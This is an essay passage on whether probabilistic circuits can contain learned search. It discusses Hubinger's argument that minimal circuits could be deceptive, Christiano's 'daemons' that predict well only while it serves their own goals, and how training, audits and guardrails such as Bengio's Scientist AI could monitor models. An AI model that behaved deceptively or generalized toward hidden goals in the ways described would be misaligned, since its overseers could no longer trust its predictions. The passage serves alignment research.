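Another condition is pressure for short descriptions. Suppose a model must output the route through one long maze. Listing the correct turn at 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a route through any maze can be a few hundred characters long. A learner that prefers short descriptions might therefore select the general program, even after training on only one maze.

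Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in models that can store intermediate results, can use a wide range of computations, or have to predict people. People often plan, so the mechanisms for predicting them might also work for planning.

Other conditions make learned search less likely. A penalty on running time favors working out useful rules in advance. A lookup table that learns each output separately can never be a learned optimizer. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so a search procedure has to be useful while it is still half built. Based on the effect of time penalties, Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer, though they call this speculative.

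### The smallest circuit for a problem

A boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It is far more general than a probabilistic circuit. It can use any input or intermediate result any number of times, and a large enough one can reproduce any computation with a fixed time limit.

Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, his term for a system with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. Such a system might stop predicting well when circumstances change.

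Christiano suspected that the answer is no, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict. But he saw two obstacles to a proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's reasoning could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. A proof therefore can't rely on an efficient procedure for shrinking every daemon.

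### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the smallest circuit could be dangerous after all. The argument concerns deceptive behavior, which Hubinger defines loosely as generalizing from training in a way that leads to a malign failure. It has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches some average score works by learning. Given a task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it. "Classify this image using these labeled examples" could be one such task.
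2. Suppose that on one task in the set, the policy that this circuit finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into a single large task. Each episode begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then follows that task's rules and rewards to the end.
4. A policy's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the original ones, so the same circuits reach the required score in both cases. The smallest of them is therefore also the same.
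5. That circuit behaves deceptively on one of the original tasks, which is now part of the large task. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive.

In symbols, if V is the expected score of a policy π and the set 𝒯 contains the original tasks, the fourth step is

$$V_{\text{combined}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}V_T(\pi)$$

With three tasks and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, both sides equal 0.8.

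The circuit is as small as possible, but its internal search need not favor small policies. If it favors policies with short descriptions instead, it may select a dangerous one with goals of its own. Hubinger leaves open whether some training objective could make the inner search favor small circuits too.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the proof uses no facts about deception or search. If we replace "deceptive" with "sometimes outputs an odd number", every step still works. The proof shows only that a problem about many tasks is equivalent to a problem about one. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general, but replied that the story about search makes the first two assumptions plausible. The reduction is valid, but almost all the support for its conclusion comes from those assumptions.

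### Hard-coding the policies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write a program that does it directly. Such a program would be faster. Minimizing the circuit should therefore remove the search and anything else it doesn't need, leaving only the search's results, perhaps as rules that identify the task and run the right policy.

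Hubinger replied that storing the results takes too many gates when there are enough tasks. Suppose each hard-coded policy takes 1,000 gates, while a circuit that learns takes 10 million gates however many tasks there are. With more than 10,000 tasks, the learning circuit is smaller. Hubinger's example is minimizing an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it seems hard to do better than gradient descent.

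Shah accepted that a table would not work for such a large set but still expected good direct methods to beat learning. Whether a circuit needs to search depends on the tasks. If all the functions have the form ax² + bx + c with a > 0, the minimum is at −b/(2a), and a circuit that computes this formula needs neither a table nor a search. No such formula exists for convex functions in general. Hubinger's assumption is therefore plausible for varied tasks without a shared shortcut, but nobody has proved it for any realistic set of tasks.

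### Does gradient descent favor search?

Some alignment researchers doubt that the assumption describes trained neural networks. When computation is unlimited, the shortest program for a hard problem is often "try everything and keep the best". But gradient descent adjusts a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed memory. Every candidate the network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better rule for choosing an answer directly. Gradient descent is also at most weakly biased toward short descriptions. On this view, a trained network is more likely to contain many rules of thumb than a procedure for comparing plans.

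Critics reply that this argument applies mainly to brute-force search. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using analogies, so they consider very few complete solutions. A network could similarly combine learned rules with a short search. Critics also argue that simple behaviors occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find them. But in some models, such as a single square matrix, almost every setting of the weights is about as complex as any other.

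A theorem from November 2026 settles a small part of this dispute. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. They proved that gradient-based training can teach a two-layer Transformer to do this, and that the result also works on graphs it has not seen. They also constructed Transformers whose look-ahead grows exponentially with depth. With k layers, for k of at least 3, it reaches

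$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten.

The training data in the theorem consisted of carefully chosen examples of depth-first search, so the Transformer learned to imitate an existing search algorithm. This shows that gradient descent can produce a model that searches, but not that training would favor search if it rewarded only correct answers. The look-ahead in the chess network described earlier is better evidence that it would, though only for one game.

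### What carries over to probabilistic circuits

Hubinger's reduction combines tasks only by averaging scores, which works for any class of models, including probabilistic circuits. If the smallest probabilistic circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. But the reduction's first assumption requires a circuit that can run a learning algorithm, and it is doubtful that a compact probabilistic circuit can.

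The learners in earlier sections don't look for the smallest circuit either. They search for a circuit with high likelihood, and those that penalize size, such as Lowd and Domingos's, trade some likelihood for fewer edges. We could therefore learn little about the circuits they produce from a proof that minimal circuits are safe, or from a proof that they are dangerous.

The circuit's structure gives a stronger reason to doubt that it searches. Zhao, Poupart and Gordon (2016), in *A Unified Approach for Learning the Parameters of Sum-Product Networks*, show how to expand any smooth and decomposable circuit into a sum over trees. Each tree starts at the root and includes one child of each sum node it reaches and all children of each product node it reaches. If every leaf covers a single variable, each tree has exactly one leaf per variable. A tree's value is the product of its leaf values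 and the weights on its edges, and the circuit's value is the sum of the values of all such trees.

The two-variable circuit from the first section has two of these trees, one for each branch. Evaluating the circuit with every leaf and weight set to 1 gives the number of trees. A product of 100 sum nodes, each with two leaves, has 301 nodes but contains 2¹⁰⁰ trees, or about 10³⁰.

So no term can use the same variable twice. Martens and Medabalimi, who proved the bound for spanning trees, point out that such a circuit can't even square a number one of its nodes computed, because the square would multiply leaves for the same variable.

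An ordinary circuit can't take the larger of two computed numbers either, which is why the umbrella circuit needed a max node. Let r be the chance of rain. The best choice is worth the larger of 80 − 10r and 100 − 100r, so its value has a kink at r = 2/9. Each term of an ordinary circuit uses r at most once, through a single leaf for rain, so the circuit's value is always a straight line in r.

The absence of loops, by comparison, rules out much less, since the chess network has no loops either.

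### A selection that needs only one reading

These limits still allow some kinds of selection. Suppose a shopper sees 20 offers, each with a price from 1 to 10, and always buys the cheapest, taking the earlier one in a tie. A circuit can go through the offers in order, with a separate node for each of the at most 200 combinations of the cheapest offer so far and its price. Each new price either leaves the combination unchanged or replaces it. After the last offer, a leaf for the shopper's choice gives probability 1 to the stored offer.

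This takes fewer than 20,000 product nodes and gives the right answer for all 10²⁰ possible lists of prices. The circuit is smooth and decomposable, and each term uses each price once. Its connections contain a separate branch for every possible outcome of a comparison, so it never compares two computed numbers. Still, it goes through candidates and keeps the one with the lowest price, which comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Using each variable only once is therefore not enough to rule out learned search.

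The method works because each offer can be judged by a single variable. It fails when many candidates depend on the same variables, as routes through a maze do. Suppose a maze is 30 cells wide, with one variable for each possible wall, and the question is whether some route leads from top to bottom without going back up. The upper half of the maze determines which of the 30 cells at the middle can be reached from the entrance, and the lower half determines which of them lead to the exit. A route exists if the two sets share a cell.

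If the circuit's first split separates the two halves, the circuit needs at least 2³⁰ − 1 products at that split, or about a billion, because of the separation rank described in the section on compilation. Other splits are unlikely to help much, since a grid has no narrow place to cut. An ordinary program can find the answer in a few thousand steps by marking the cells it can reach, row by row.

Ma and Sojoudi's Transformer avoids this problem by writing out its search. The whole graph stays in its input, so it can look up the same connections again for every token it writes. Generating tokens one at a time from a probabilistic circuit doesn't have the same effect. If each token is sampled from the circuit's own conditional probabilities, the finished sequence follows the distribution the circuit already represented, and every term of that distribution uses each variable once. An outside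 program can still search by comparing the circuit's answers and choosing new queries, as the previous section described.

Training would also have to find the selecting circuit. This circuit would fit data about shoppers better, because identifying the cheapest offer helps predict purchases. However, its 200 combinations need very specific connections, and a partial version might improve the likelihood only a little. Shao and Liu's circuits also left most of their capacity unused when trained without a teacher. We don't know whether EM or gradient descent would find a selection procedure like this one, but a person who knew the data could easily build it in by hand.

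### Leaves and weights from neural networks

The argument from structure covers sums, products and simple leaves, but a leaf can be much more complicated. *Learning Deep Mixtures of Gaussian Process Experts Using Sum-Product Networks* (2018) describes leaves as distributions over any subset of variables that the user specifies. If one leaf covered every variable and contained a neural network, the circuit would effectively be that network, and we could infer nothing about what happens inside it from the circuit's smoothness and decomposability.

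A table can replace the network in a small leaf. A leaf over five binary variables has only 32 possible complete inputs, so someone could run the network on all of them and store the results. The circuit would represent exactly the same distribution, and any search inside the leaf would be gone. With 50 binary variables, the table would need about 10¹⁵ entries, which is too many for this to be practical.

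For weights, what matters is whether the network that generates them receives the query. *HyperSPNs* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2021) uses a small neural network to generate the weights of a large circuit. It divides the weights into groups and learns a short list of numbers for each group, which the network expands into the full set. In an example with 1,000 variables, this reduces about a million trainable parameters to about 50,000. The method also reduces overfitting. It gave a better test likelihood on all but two of the 20 standard datasets than weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small.

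The network in a HyperSPN does not take the query as input, so it produces the same weights for every query. A programmer could run it once, save the weights and delete the network. This would leave an ordinary circuit, so the argument from structure applies in full.

That argument would fail if a network calculated the weights from the query itself, because a variable could then affect a term twice, through its leaf and through the weights. The circuit could still sum exactly over the variables the network doesn't receive, but the network could search for weights that suit each query. The Transformer in the system by Yidou-Weng and colleagues already plays a similar role.

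### Predicting planners and planning

The circuit for the 20 offers imitates a shopper's choice without having the shopper's preference for low prices. Suppose real shoppers buy the cheapest offer 95% of the time and the second cheapest otherwise. A circuit trained for likelihood would learn to give the two offers probabilities of 95% and 5%, since copying the shoppers' mistakes improves its score. Copying them would not help a circuit that selected offers to save money.

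The distinction is harder to draw inside a neural network. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information about future outputs that researchers can read from a network's internal activity and information that the network uses. Being able to read the information does not establish that the network plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that anyone could predict the future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the model needs no plan.

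Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest always wrote "a".

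Hanna and Ameisen tested for causation by changing the models' internal activity. Turning off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening those features fivefold often corrected models that had failed. On rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the models shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

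A very small probabilistic circuit can satisfy both conditions:

$$0.7\,(\text{an})(\text{accountant})+0.3\,(\text{a})(\text{bookkeeper})$$

To generate text, a program picks one of the two branches at random and writes both of its words. The first branch causes both "accountant" and the "an" before it, and deleting that branch removes both. But the circuit never compares the two nouns or scores them against a goal. So latent planning in this sense doesn't require search, and evidence for it doesn't establish that a model is a learned optimizer.

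Hubinger and colleagues' concern about predicting people still applies to large models, since accurately predicting a planner may require reproducing much of its planning. A probabilistic circuit's structure limits how much planning it can reproduce at a practical size, which is more than enough for the offers but not enough for the maze.

Other people's planning can also affect a circuit through its training data. Suppose a circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves in a card game, and the opponent knows which games will be used for training. The opponent could play honestly in those games and bluff afterwards. A program that relied on the circuit's predictions would then lose. Inspecting the circuit for search would not reveal why, because the opponent did all the planning.

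## Whether search during training is easier to monitor

Developers can inspect the finished circuit, watch the search that produces it, and check how the circuit's answers change the data that will train the next version. Inspection cannot reveal, for example, that an opponent bluffs only in unrecorded games, because that bluffing leaves no trace in the circuit's structure. All three checks are easier when the search takes place before deployment, but they can still miss some serious errors.

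### The records that learners leave

A program can record a LearnSPN run as a list of tests and cuts. Each entry holds the rows and columns involved, the G statistics and the resulting groups. A column test on NLTCS, which has 16 variables, compares at most 120 pairs, and a reviewer could recompute the G statistic for any pair from four counts. Searches that edit a complete circuit produce longer lists. On the Netflix data, LearnPSDD made roughly 980 edits and Strudel 1,450. LearnPSDD's record can also include the scores of the edits it rejected, so a reviewer can see how close each decision was.

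Weight training leaves a much larger record. The most accurate RAT-SPN for MNIST had 8.5 million weights, and a single update can change all of them. At four bytes per weight, saving them after each of 10,000 updates would take 340 gigabytes. That fits on a disk, but nobody could read it, and one weight's history means little when the hidden states start out interchangeable. SymCircuit falls in between. Its log can list every circuit tried and the reward for each, but the reasons for trying them are in a Transformer's weights.

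Even a short log may not reveal a mistake. In the earlier coin-flip example, LearnSPN's log would contain three correctly computed tests, even though the circuit misses the dependence among the three variables.

The main advantage of search during training is that nobody depends on the circuit yet, so developers can stop the search, return to an earlier state and run it again with one thing changed. If they suspect that one hospital's records are wrong, they can learn a second circuit without them and run the same queries on both. Changing the random seed shows which splits depend on chance. Strudel took about seven minutes on the Netflix data, so dozens of reruns would be practical there, but retraining the largest circuits may not be.

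### A warning sign for overfitting

Tracking one number can sometimes reveal overfitting in a training run with millions of weight changes. In *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) measure how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the current weights. At a sharp peak, a small change in the weights lowers the log-likelihood a lot, which often means that the weights fit noise in the training data.

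The full description of this curvature is the Hessian, a table with one second derivative for every pair of weights. For 8.5 million weights, it would have about 7 × 10¹³ entries. Suresh and colleagues use only its trace, the sum of the entries that pair each weight with itself. These entries are easy to compute because a circuit's value is a sum over trees, as the previous section explained, and each tree uses a given weight at most once. The value is therefore a straight-line function of any single weight, and the second derivative of its logarithm is minus the square of the first. Ignoring the sign, the trace for a record x is

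$$\sum_{n,c}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(x)}{\partial\theta_{n,c}}\right)^2=\sum_{n,c}\left(\frac{F_{n,c}(x)}{\theta_{n,c}}\right)^2$$

where F is the flow that EM already computes. One upward and one downward pass per record are enough, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of records. Computing the exact trace is generally impractical for deep neural networks, which have to rely on estimates.

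A small example shows why the trace can detect memorization. Suppose the root is a sum node with 100 children, each with weight 0.01, and each child gives probability 1 to a different training record. The root gives each record a probability of 0.01, so the matching child's probability is 100 times the root's, and the weights at the root contribute 100² = 10,000 to the trace. If the root instead has two children that each cover half of the records evenly, the contribution is 2² = 4. However, 100 real and clearly separate groups would also give 10,000, so a high value doesn't prove overfitting but is a reason to check the validation data.

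In an experiment with 5% of a spiral-shaped dataset, the fit to the training data kept improving while the fit to the validation data got worse. The trace rose as this gap widened. Suresh and colleagues then added a sharpness penalty to training and tested it on the 20 standard binary datasets, using different shares of the training data.

| Share of training data used | Average improvement in test log-likelihood | Average reduction in sharpness |
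|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.12% | 23.04% |
| 5% | 2.19% | 15.32% |
| 10% | 0.27% | 10.42% |
| 50% | −0.48% | 5.55% |
| 100% | −0.31% | 4.04% |

The penalty helped most when data were scarce. With half of the data or more, sharpness still fell but predictions got slightly worse. Low sharpness is therefore weaker evidence that a circuit will do well on new data once training penalizes sharpness. The trace also can't detect a misleading table, because a circuit can fit biased records without overfitting.

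### What exact queries can verify

Auditing a finished circuit is easier than auditing most generative models. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model of patient records combines a certain drug with an allergy to it. With many neural networks, the auditor would have to generate records and count the matches. A one-in-a-billion combination would take about a billion records to appear once. A smooth and decomposable circuit gives the exact probability in one pass. Auditors can also use such circuits to compare predicted loan approval rates for two groups, or to confirm that an impossible combination has probability zero.

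This works for any event that fixes some variables and leaves the others open, and for some more complicated events, such as the rules that Ctrl-G checks with a finite automaton. But the probability of an arbitrary logical condition can be too hard to compute even for a trivial circuit. If 100 binary variables are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, the probability that a formula is true is its number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula is #P-hard, although the circuit has only one product node.

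The auditor also has to think of each event to check. A circuit over 20 binary variables can answer about 3.5 billion marginal queries, so an auditor who checks a thousand has covered about one in 3.5 million. A program could look for problems, for example by finding the most common type of applicant among those the circuit expects a bank to reject. But this is a marginal MAP query, which can be hard even for a deterministic circuit, so a thorough audit may need the kind of search that the circuit was supposed to avoid.

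Exact queries also cannot settle what a hidden state means. For the 100-row table used to explain LearnSPN, splitting the rows by X gives

$$0.5\,(X{:}0)(Y{:}0.2)+0.5\,(X{:}1)(Y{:}0.8)$$

and splitting them by Y gives

$$0.5\,(X{:}0.2)(Y{:}0)+0.5\,(X{:}0.8)(Y{:}1)$$

Both circuits assign probability 0.4 to each of the two combinations where X and Y agree and 0.1 to each of the other two, so every query about X and Y has the same answer in both. Yet their branches stand for different things. An auditor can compute exactly which values go with a branch, but calling that branch "patients with flu" is an interpretation that the probabilities don't establish.

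### Watching hidden states form

Shao and Liu's October 2026 study, which found that circuits use only part of their capacity, also tracked hidden states during training. The circuits modeled 16-by-16 crops of ImageNet photographs, with a tree of hidden variables above the pixels. In the main run, each hidden variable had 256 states. At several points in training, Shao and Liu computed the probability of each state of one hidden variable for every image in a fixed set.

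Uncertainty about an image's state, measured by entropy, fell from a median of 3.14 nats to 1.23 in the first 50 updates, and to 0.82 by update 800. These values are equivalent to 23, 3.4 and 2.3 equally likely states. Nearly all of this narrowing happened in less than one pass through the data.

The states took much longer to settle. Only 23% of images had the same most probable state at update 400 as at update 50, and 48% had the same one at update 800 as at update 400. Among the 20% of images with the least uncertainty at update 400, that second figure was 86%. Most images were clearly assigned to a state after 50 updates, but many names given to the states then would soon have been wrong.

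Low uncertainty alone doesn't show that the states distinguish between images, because every image might be assigned to the same state. Shao and Liu therefore also measured how evenly the whole set of images was spread across the states. The states distinguish between images if the set covers many states but each image clearly belongs to a few. The spread became less even at first and recovered later.

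These measurements helped predict which training runs would go well. Across 19 ways of setting the starting weights, uncertainty after two passes through the data had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the final validation likelihood, so lower uncertainty went with a better result. Across ten candidate trees, the correlation was −0.93 with uncertainty measured before any training, and the tree with the lowest uncertainty was the best. Choosing both the tree and the starting weights this way improved the final score by 8.7 to 11.6 nats per image, compared with scores of about −2,500 for most of the circuits.

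Developers can therefore spot some poor runs early and with little compute, at least on data like these. But the measurements only show whether the states are distinct and in use. They would be the same whether a state detected blue skies or one photographer's watermark.

There seems to be little evidence on whether people understand learned circuits. *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2021) addresses how to explain sum-product networks using context-specific independence, where variables are independent in some situations but not in others, as in "Fever and cough are unrelated among patients with flu." A doctor can read such a statement but may still not understand the circuit. Researchers could test understanding directly by asking people to predict the circuit's answers to new questions, then comparing those who had seen the explanations with those who had not.

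### Reasons for single answers

A circuit leaves some record of how it reached an answer. In the two-variable circuit, observing X = 1 raises the left branch's weight to 87%, so most of the prediction for Y comes from that branch. However, this helps explain the prediction only if someone knows what the left branch represents. The search that created the branch ended before anyone asked the question, and it did not evaluate this case. By contrast, a chess program that searches before each move can list the replies it evaluated and show why it rejected an alternative.

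Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this visible reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Errors also spread differently. A search at query time that happens to miss the best option affects only that answer, while an error in a finished circuit affects every later query that uses the faulty part. For example, changing the left branch's weight from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers P(Y=1) from 0.60 to 0.55 and P(Y=1 | X=1) from 0.735 to 0.709. A bug in a search program can also recur across queries, though, and correcting a circuit once fixes all later answers, provided somebody notices the error.

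### Training without a stake in the outcome

Even a circuit that passes these checks can change the world it describes. The Scientist AI proposal, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025, tries to keep such effects from shaping what a model learns. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favoring any outcome. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.)

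LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, an overview from the research organization where Bengio is scientific director, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. The design aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two. It has three main parts:

- A preparation step separates facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated that the Earth is flat", so the model learns that someone made the claim and has to judge separately whether it is true.
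- A neural network, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is, given the prepared data.
- Ordinary program code decides what to do with the estimate. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor expects that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also requires training to be consequence-invariant, as described in the first section. This requirement applies to the training score, the update rule and the rule for choosing between saved versions, and it covers predicted and desired effects as well as real ones.

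The paper also states a formal version of the condition. Let σ be a relabeling that swaps future events without changing the past or the prior probability of anything. A training score J is consequence-invariant if, for every Predictor Q and every such σ,

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

Suppose two futures, A and B, are equally probable beforehand. If a score rewards a Predictor for bringing about A, swapping the labels would make it reward the Predictor for bringing about B instead, which breaks the rule. A score that only compares predictions with fixed records does not change when the labels are swapped.

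Bengio and colleagues point out a gap in this symmetry. In their example, a position on a line moves left or right at random, and published forecasts slightly change the odds. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the position toward +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behavior would steer it toward −5. But it could steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. They also acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a model's answers alone.

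### A circuit learned once from fixed data

For most circuit learners, a reviewer can trace every input to the score and fairly easily confirm that the training code contains no signal from consequences. LearnSPN's tests use counts from a table, EM's updates use flows computed from the same table, and LearnPSDD's score depends only on that table and the circuit's size. Whoever picks the learner's settings must also use fixed data, because choosing between finished circuits is part of the selection.

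SymCircuit uses reinforcement learning without breaking the rule, because its reward depends only on stored records. But people can make even a simple learner break it. If a manager keeps rerunning LearnSPN until customers accept more of the circuit's recommendations, the choice of circuit depends on its consequences, even though the code has not changed.

Meeting this condition does not make a circuit a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to approach the Bayesian posterior, which accounts for uncertainty about the model itself. Most circuit learners instead return a single circuit with fitted weights.

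### A circuit that changes its own data

Many organizations update their models with new data that the old model's answers may have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces this idea to work on economic forecasting that began in 1928.

Suppose a bank charges higher interest when a circuit predicts a higher risk of default, and the higher interest causes more defaults. If the forecast is p, the true default rate becomes

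$$q(p)=0.05+0.6\,p$$

The first circuit was learned from loans made before the bank priced by risk, and it predicts 5%. When the bank acts on this prediction, the rate rises to 8%. A circuit learned from the new loans predicts 8%, and acting on that raises the rate to 9.8%. The next round raises it to 10.9%, and further rounds continue until the rate settles at 12.5%, where the forecast and the result agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

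The circuit would pass an accuracy check at this point, because it forecasts a default rate of 12.5% and 12.5% of borrowers default. But only 5% would default without risk-based interest. The bank could detect this by charging a random sample of borrowers the basic rate, regardless of their forecasts. Their default rate would be 5%, and the gap between that and 12.5% would show how much the forecasts were changing the outcome.

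Each retraining run in this example fits a fixed table, and no run rewards a circuit for its effects. Bengio and colleagues allow this kind of retraining, because later outcomes may enter a new dataset for a later run. Repeated retraining still favors forecasts that reproduce themselves, even though no single run selects for them. The rule therefore removes a direct incentive to influence borrowers, but the forecasts can continue to influence them.

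The result is different if the bank deploys several circuits and keeps the one with the best log-likelihood on the loans made under that circuit's forecasts. A circuit that always predicts 2% produces a default rate of about 6%, and its average log-likelihood is −0.26 nats. The accurate forecast of 12.5% scores −0.38. The false forecast scores better because it keeps interest low, which makes defaults rarer and easier to predict. Here the side effect is good for borrowers, but a harmful effect would raise the score just as much if it made outcomes more predictable. Consequence-invariant training rules out choosing between circuits in this way.

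Scientist AI handles such cases by treating the release of a forecast as an action whose effects the Predictor must estimate. The program then looks for a forecast that remains correct after its release, which here is 12.5%. The guardrail also compares the risk of harm with and without the forecast. If withholding the forecast would keep the default rate at 5%, releasing it raises the log-odds of default by

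$$\ln\frac{0.125}{0.875}-\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 1.0$$

so a guardrail with a lower threshold would withhold it.

Sometimes several forecasts would make themselves true. If a forecast above 50% starts a bank run with probability 0.9, and a lower forecast leaves the probability at 0.1, then 0.9 and 0.1 are both accurate forecasts with the same expected log-likelihood. They can't be ranked by accuracy, but the choice between them matters a great deal to the bank's customers. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding program, where people can read the code and audit the written criteria it follows.

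### When retraining settles down

In the loan example, the default rate rises by 0.6 points for each point added to the forecast. If it rose by more than one point, retraining would push the forecasts higher and higher. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped. The log-likelihood of a circuit with hidden states usually has many peaks, so this theorem does not cover circuit learning in general.

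Other learners update after each new batch instead of retraining from scratch. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that they converge to stability, however the data change in response to the model, if their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. This condition has to be checked for each circuit-learning algorithm, and greedy changes to the circuit's structure could make that difficult.

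Kalra, Rashwan and colleagues describe a learner of this kind in *Online Structure Learning for Feed-Forward and Recurrent Sum-Product Networks*. It looks for correlations in arriving data and changes the circuit's structure to represent them. Feedback can then affect which nodes exist as well as their weights. Suppose bank staff phone applicants whom the circuit rates as risky, most of whom live in one district, and many of them withdraw their applications. In the new data, living in that district will correlate with withdrawing, and the learner may add nodes for this. A log of the change would show the correlation, which is real, but not that the bank's calls had caused it. To find this out, a reviewer would also need a record of the earlier forecasts and what staff did with them.

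Feedback can be especially damaging when a model trains on text or images it generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that repeated training on generated text can erase parts of the original distribution. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the next circuit learns from 1,000 generated records, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the event. A circuit fitted only to those records may give the event a probability of zero, and no later generation can then recover it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a proof that retraining of this kind converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

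### Objections to Scientist AI

Some critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, because records can show that two things go together without showing that one causes the other, as in the umbrella example. The usual reply is that a system can learn a good deal from assumptions such as "causes come before effects" and from reports of past experiments. The Scientist AI design also allows a separate program to propose new experiments, subject to the guardrail. This answers the objection in principle, but that program needs its own safety argument, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

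A related criticism is that an honest answer can be dangerous. Asked how to cure cancer, a predictor with no goals might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the research. The guardrail is partly meant for such cases, but it depends on someone specifying the right harm. The paper acknowledges that choosing this harm is very difficult, and its guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse of honest predictions.

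Others worry that the system would arrive too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says the approach needs only a different training objective and different data processing. That may understate the cost, because the Predictor in the 2026 paper does not start from an existing language model, which suggests a full training run. The paper also lists requirements for the preparation step without giving a complete algorithm.

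The criticism most relevant to circuits is that fixed data do not determine a single model. The essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that many policies can fit the same historical records and behave differently later, so a predictor might ignore its effects on the world during training but not afterwards. Bengio and colleagues respond with a bound:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\;\le\;C\times R$$

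The paper groups Predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and provides no assurance. The paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed in practice. Testers could show that R is larger than claimed by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

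The rarity of dangerous weight settings is, alone, weak evidence that training won't find them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random weight settings and training regularly finds those. The argument depends on the training score not guiding training toward the dangerous settings. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious way the score could do this. The score might still do it by rewarding accuracy, for example if a model that plans internally is better at predicting people who plan.

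For R, Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which might have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a particularly bad assumption for a circuit because many queries use the same nodes. If one leaf gives too low a probability to a phrase that often comes before a crisis, the circuit could misjudge all 10,000 messages containing that phrase. If 1% of circuits had that faulty leaf, close to 1% could make every mistake.
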